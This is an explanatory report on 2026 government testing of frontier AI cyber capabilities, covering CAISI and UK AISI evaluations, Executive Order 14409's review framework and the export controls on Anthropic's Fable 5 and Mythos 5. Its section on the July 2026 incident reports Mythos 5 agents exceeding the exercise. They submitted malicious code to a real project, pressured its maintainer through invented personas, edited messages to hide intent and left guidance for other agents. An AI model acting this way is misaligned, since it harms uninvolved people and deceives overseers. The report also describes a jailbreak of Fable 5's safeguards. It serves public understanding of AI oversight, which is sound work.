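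CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 about 21 percent on the same benchmark less than a week earlier, so small gaps shouldn't carry much weight. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

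The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and it finished once in ten attempts. So Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Neither institute had any power over the release of the weights four days later.

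Both reports appeared after officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, which assigns other agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark. The Wall Street Journal attributed this account to unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

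By mid-July CAISI was publishing again, at least about Chinese models. Khanna complained that the new reports left out propaganda and censorship, which the administration had asked CAISI to study in its action plan. A report on a Chinese competitor also included official figures for Mythos Preview, a model closed to the public.

### Testing in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The institute says it has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available. Its cyber tests include short tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks.

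UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, when only selected partners could use it. The model finished the corporate network exercise in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (AI Security Institute). The averages show the size of the advance better than the three full completions, since chance can greatly affect the number of successes in only ten attempts.

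Developers seem to use UK AISI's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but outsiders can't tell.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July, UK AISI's own testing caused a security incident. Its staff were comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access for downloading tools. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

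In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It used accounts in the names of several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering help to other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

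The activity began on July 25. On July 28 general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the test systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The prompt cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with proper instructions.

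The testers had given the agents their internet connection, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. UK AISI had accepted that risk with weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The maintainer's caution stopped the code, though the maintainer had never agreed to take part in a government test. Official testers remove the protections that would otherwise limit the damage because they want to see the most a model can do. CAISI also tests models with their filters off, so it needs strong containment as much as UK AISI does.

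In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulated setting to test whether the agent had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other models behaved similarly.

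Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is probably in a test.

UK AISI has since tightened its containment and monitoring (AISI, 2026) and now requires staff to justify internet access in each evaluation. The incident is also evidence that testing is useful, because partners already had access to Mythos 5 in June, but only an evaluation in July revealed this behaviour. UK AISI published its account within a week of finding the problem, although no law required it to.

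### The case for and against relying on consent

CAISI is weak partly because it is small. It has about $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. A House bill would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, still far less than UK AISI's. CAISI's staff are widely thought to be among the government's best technical people, but a small team can examine only so many models in the short time before a release.

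Developers decide whether to sign an agreement with CAISI, which version of a model to hand over and how long to wait for the findings. More money would not change that, give CAISI a veto over releases or oblige it to publish its findings. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to hand its model over late, and one that never signs has no obligations to CAISI.

Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that five leading companies have signed agreements that no law required, and that developers have given officials unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. According to Budd, NIST's experts have also become a trusted resource for the companies by working with them. If a bad result could block a product, companies would have reason to show testers less and to bring lawyers into every technical disagreement. Voluntary testers can also start work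 on an unfinished model, when flaws are easier to fix.

This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the alternative. Companies do give access, but that doesn't prove they are candid, because outsiders can't know what they held back. The argument also gives little support for keeping the results secret once a model is on sale. By then, publishing them can't disrupt the launch, and CAISI could leave out details that would help an attacker.

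The comparison with Britain suggests that needing developers' consent is only part of CAISI's problem. UK AISI can't veto releases either, but it works closely with other British agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its technology chief also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI lost two heads in four months and had its publications paused. When the administration acted against a model CAISI had tested, other officials made the decision.

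## The June 2026 executive order and the unpublished review framework

CAISI's agreements had already given the government one way to see unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a second and gave the NSA the leading role. Most of the order is about general cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start making their networks safer and to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with how developers release their models.

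### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to produce a test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary procedure for reviewing the most capable ones.

The first step is a test, which the text in the Federal Register calls a "classified benchmarking process" and limits to "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the order.

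The agencies then set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order does not specify whether the threshold is a score, a list of tasks or something else. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did.

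The NSA director makes the determination and must consult other officials, but does not need their agreement. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the determination as covering individual models, which makes sense because someone has to apply the threshold. The order sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to challenge one.

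Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). This is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA could test much as any customer would, but less so of an unreleased one, because the agency can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. The order itself gives the label no legal consequences, though officials could cite the label to justify using some other power against the model.

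Once the threshold exists, a developer can ask officials whether a model still under development exceeds it. If they say it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners".

Many reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the government's early access as 30 days before public release, and CBS News also omits the trusted partners. The difference can be weeks. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to selected companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the order's wording, officials could have the model from September 1. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, they would get it on October 16, 15 days after the selected companies. Partners used Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before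 Anthropic announced it, so under the second reading the government would have received it after they did.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. The order also does not address models that the developer updates after the review.

In the last step, developers can "collaborate" with the government to select trusted partners, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. In April officials had opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations to Mythos Preview. Such disagreements can now be raised within a regular procedure, but the order does not specify how to resolve them. Neither side has a veto, and the order does not forbid a developer from admitting a company that officials dislike.

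Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Britain has the most at stake because UK AISI tests unreleased models under its own agreements. If Britain counted as a trusted partner, a developer that followed the procedure might have to let the US government examine a model before UK AISI could.

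### What the ban on licensing leaves open

Section 3(c), the part of the order that developers most wanted, bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorizing a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. TechTarget reported that Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach".

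The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so it does not prohibit licensing under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

Ten days after the signing, the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Whether export law covers such models is disputed, but Anthropic could not have won that dispute by citing section 3(c). A developer can take part in the voluntary review, do everything officials ask and still receive an export-control letter. The clause has some political value because a company can use it to remind the White House of its own policy, but it offers no legal protection against the government's other powers.

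### The draft that Trump did not sign

The White House had considered stronger measures in the spring. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss the dangers of models like Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May officials were considering a requirement that the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Section 3 does not include this requirement.

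The draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21 already relied on voluntary review, but with a window of 90 days. The White House later cut the window to 30 days, which is the best clue to why Trump called off the signing. The signed order also opens with a promise not to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that a lead in cyber ability may last only a few months, so a developer that waited ninety days could lose most of its lead before its first outside partner used the model. A thirty-day window reduces that risk but leaves officials less time to test the model and get the flaws it finds repaired. Thirty days is enough for initial testing and for warning the owners of vulnerable systems, but probably not for much repair work.

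### What is known of the framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. The official added that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. In saying so, the official acknowledged that the framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified.

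The next day White House staff briefed several companies. According to Forlini's sources, they included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. Officials showed the document but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely on memory, as Axios reported in September. It is unclear how much they knew beforehand. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details before the meeting. That is hard to reconcile with the report that three of them had commented on a draft, unless the final version differed substantially from it.

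Nearly everything else comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. In the table, the last column draws on Axios and Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The middle column gives the text of the order and the White House's statements.

| Subject | Order or official statement | Leaked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above the cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
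| Open-weight models | No exemption | Outside the framework, which disclaims any restriction on them after release |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Security | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security hosting, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
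| Reviewers | NSA director makes the designation | Officials from several offices, with no single agency in charge |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | No known list |
| Publication | Order silent; official declines to "broadcast" it | No plan to publish |

If the leaks are accurate, the definition has changed since June. The order covers only cyber capabilities, while the leaked phrase "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The framework may therefore cover more kinds of risk than the order, but a narrower range of models. Companies still lacked a working definition in September. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers, "you know what I mean".

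Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This avoids spending a month reviewing a version that the developer later changes. But flaws are harder to fix just before a launch, when the company has customers waiting and a date in mind.

The limit on employees' access is the most puzzling detail. Nolan took it to apply to the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of a new model while the government examined it. That would be a large step, because the order does not cover a company's internal use of its models. The limit might equally apply to government employees. The order makes protection against insider risk a condition of government access, and logs of who accessed a model would serve that purpose. Without the document, nobody outside the process can tell which reading is right.

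### The exemption for open-weight models

The exemption is odd from a security point of view. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release should matter more for an open model than for one its developer can switch off. The reported disclaimer applies to open models "once they've been released", so it may not stop an American developer from offering one for review beforehand. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could do this.

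The exemption is partly practical, because many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to send unreleased products to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for such models. Officials have considered other tools, including a licence requirement that would effectively cut off American access and a public warning against Chinese models.

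That explains why the framework can't deal with Moonshot AI or Alibaba, but not why it leaves out American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the August briefing, in which Nvidia took part. These contacts suggest that Huang may have obtained the exemption, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

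Developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. An open developer avoids a possible month-long delay and can use the time to catch up, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. OpenAI's use of the review makes this preference seem plausible, even though the review ends in no certificate.

### Which models have gone through it

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a review since August. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had examined the model before its release on September 3. He called the review voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

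Astra was a good test of the system because OpenAI had judged it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had reported nothing that needed changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that this was weaker than it sounded, because the government had no power to grant or withhold approval.

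Brockman's remark also lacks the details needed to judge it. The reviewers may have tested Astra thoroughly and found its safeguards adequate, or they may have had only a few days or been more interested in what the model could do for the government. Neither Altman nor Brockman is reported to have said which agencies took part, how long they had the model or whether the NSA director designated it as covered.

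OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then concluded, under its own rules, that Astra was safe enough to release. Neither that account nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, mentions the government's review. On this evidence, OpenAI's internal rules influenced the release date more than the government's framework did.

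The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. Officials worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework probably put an existing practice into writing, as Semafor had expected.

It is unclear whether Anthropic and Google submitted Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 for review. The order does not require anyone to publish a list of reviewed models, so outsiders learn of a review only if the company or an official mentions it.

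### The dispute over publication

According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, officials told companies at a meeting in August that they would keep the framework private and that they would hold a public event to promote it. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework, and there is no sign that it has since.

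People who otherwise disagree about regulation have objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears overregulation and accused the administration of building a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from left and right was asking the government to publish the framework.

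Thierer's phrase overstates the framework on its own, because a licensing authority can refuse a licence and nothing known about this procedure allows a refusal. The phrase better describes the framework combined with export controls, since a company that declines a review has to wonder what else the government might do. Publishing the text of a voluntary procedure would not remove that threat, so it would solve only part of the problem Thierer raises.

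The charge that secrecy favours large companies is stronger. Three leading developers commented on a draft, and they and other invited firms saw the final text. A firm that was not invited has to plan a launch without knowing whether officials will want its model for a month, whom to call or what happens to the weights. This hardly matters yet for most small companies, because their models are probably too weak to qualify, but it matters a great deal to a company that is about to catch up with the leaders. The White House can fairly reply that some smaller firms attended the briefing, but they too left without a copy.

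A column in Semafor gives the best defence of the administration. It concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but argues that no one yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. Any government would want to keep knowledge of a new model's offensive and defensive uses to itself.

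There is also a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A precise account of the NSA's benchmark might show attackers which techniques the agency worries about, and developers could train their models on it, which would make the scores less informative. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the public test that CAISI also uses. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the test material, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws.

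These arguments support keeping the test secret and the results confidential. They give much weaker support for keeping the threshold secret, at least if it is stated in general terms. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" capability, and it is hard to see how a similar sentence from the NSA would help a hacker. The arguments give almost no support for keeping the procedure secret, because an attacker gains no advantage from knowing which office receives a model, how long the review lasts or whether the developer gets the findings.

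The head-start argument even counts against secrecy here. The government gets advance notice only of models whose developers come forward, and companies that were not briefed may stay away because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Even briefed companies didn't know how to begin a review or how long it would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of those questions were still open a month later. The document may not answer them. If so, the White House has less to hide than its critics suppose, and publication would mainly show how unfinished the procedure is.

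Export control already offers a workable compromise. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as key length or processor speed, while classifying how it assesses the technology. For AI, it could publish a rough limit on computing power or a short list of capabilities and keep the detailed tests secret. The comparison is imperfect because key length is easy to check, while measuring how well a model hacks takes difficult experiments, and computing power is only a loose guide to the results. But a rough limit would be good enough to signal when a developer should contact the government, and the NSA could still make the final judgment using the secret tests.

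## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Executive Order 14409 was issued and before the review framework it called for existed. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The controls lasted eighteen days. Most of what the public knows about the government's letters comes from reporters who saw copies.

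### The launch and what officials knew

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic's system passed requests for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

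The filters that made this decision were smaller AI models called classifiers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filters would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin mattered in the dispute because a user could bypass the filters and still get only a harmless answer.

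Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. Since no approval procedure existed, "approved" may have meant only that the testers raised no objection.

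Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes the more modest claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. Anthropic also warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

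The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Some officials were already uneasy, partly because of Anthropic's partners for its Mythos models. The administration had approved 111 additional organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

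Officials had also told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new executive order, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The procedure being tested had not yet been fully written.

### June 11 and 12

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way around some of its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan.

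On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of other companies' frontier models were a concern. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) includes a slightly different account from a person familiar with Amazon's side, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected the government to act against the models.

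The next day moved quickly. The table gives Eastern time.

| Time on June 12 | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others discuss Fable 5. | Administration officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Dario Amodei. | A person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | An Anthropic source |
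| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials. | A person close to Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives. | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. | Axios |

Officials remember a longer effort, and one told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. They also complained that Amodei had been at a wellness retreat and unreachable, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". By Anthropic's timeline, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter came, so officials evidently kept talking after their own deadline.

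Amodei joined three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that Amazon's method was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Officials were not persuaded. One told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him this was a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

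Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a confidential letter that BIS can send to a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

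According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the rule on military intelligence in the Export Administration Regulations. His stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

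### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic shut down both models to comply with a rule it could not apply user by user. The order's text, as reported, did not require the company to cut off Americans in the United States.

The rule covered exports to anyone abroad and releases to foreign persons inside the United States. Export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Under that definition, a green-card holder in Chicago could use Fable 5, but a student there on a visa could not.

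To separate the two, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship or immigration status. A user's internet address gives at best a rough location, and a credit card does not show whether its owner is a citizen. Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, so the company could not keep serving people while it built one. Applying for individual licences was also impractical for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

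Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had selected. But many large companies employ foreign nationals, so Anthropic would still have needed each partner to work out which employees could use the model.

Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access to the two models whose safeguards officials wanted repaired, though they could still use the company's other models. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair, and that a lasting one would make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent. It is unclear how much the ban slowed the work on Fable 5. Anthropic complied without waiting for anyone to settle whether export law applied to its hosted models.

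### Talks and partial permission

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Monday, June 15, they met with Cairncross and CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department. The talks ended with the controls still in place, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

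More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluation, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to respond. They requested a reply by June 26.

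That day Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases.

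The permission also covered foreign employees, both Anthropic's own and those of every organisation listed in an annex. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nothing changed for Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but on paper still needed a licence for the public version.

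Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30 and posted that the two sides had worked "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. His use of "approve" is notable because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing of releases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

Only some former users regained access to Mythos 5 at first. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners.

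### What Anthropic changed and promised

During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the reported method. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the method in more than 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

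CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government test, but the praise notably includes the safeguards in place on June 12.

Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three undertakings by Anthropic, according to DW, which drew on a Reuters report, and the law firm Spencer Fane:

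- to look for security risks proactively and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The reported wording does not define failure or set an end date. The second commitment also covers models that did not exist when Anthropic agreed to it.

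Anthropic then published a more detailed set of promises. It said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas important to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and would assign staff to help with testing. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its fixes for independent testing. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded to get Fable 5 back.

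In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration what legal authority it relies on when it seeks changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how it records those changes. The question applies to the new classifier. Officials wanted a repair, and the controls ended after the company made one, but no published rule had required the repair or set a standard for it.

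Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would have given both sides a more precise basis for their dispute on June 12. But companies would be writing the scale that officials use to judge them, so the government would need its own testers to check the scores.

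### The two accounts

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version on June 13, and other officials added to it anonymously.

| Point in dispute | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. | The method was narrow and turned up minor vulnerabilities. |
| Other models | No other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. | Public models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. |
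| Response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. | Officials gave no details at first, and the company never refused a fix. |
| Reason for the order | A last resort after hours of pleading | A misunderstanding and a disproportionate response |

Later evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon found. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it showed ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience with export rules for hacking tools. The open letter is weaker evidence on this point, because most of the experts who signed it had not read the report.

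Anthropic then ran the comparison itself. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same evidence and could repeat the test.

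The demonstration code shows that Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, was incomplete, because it mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. Early press accounts, summarised in The AI Daily Brief's *The Fable 5 Crisis Continues* (2026), also said that Amazon's researchers had failed to get working attack code. The June 30 account does not fully match these earlier ones, although code that demonstrates one flaw falls far short of the full abilities of Mythos 5.

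The evidence on whether Anthropic refused is more mixed. Even in the White House official's account, Amodei asked for time and information, which is different from refusing to repair anything. But Sacks was right about the other half of the demand, because Amodei did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 while the company investigated. Anthropic could not reasonably have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so it could only have satisfied officials that afternoon by taking the models down.

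Officials were also right that the behaviour could be fixed. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked nearly all of it within about two weeks, but the fix made the model refuse more requests, as she had predicted.

It is still unclear what analysis the government relied on. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done it, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The White House had earlier pointed to the NSA. If CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports, its work is an odd basis for the order, unless it changed its assessment during the suspension. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not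 formally reviewed the letter and said the rules did not require them to.

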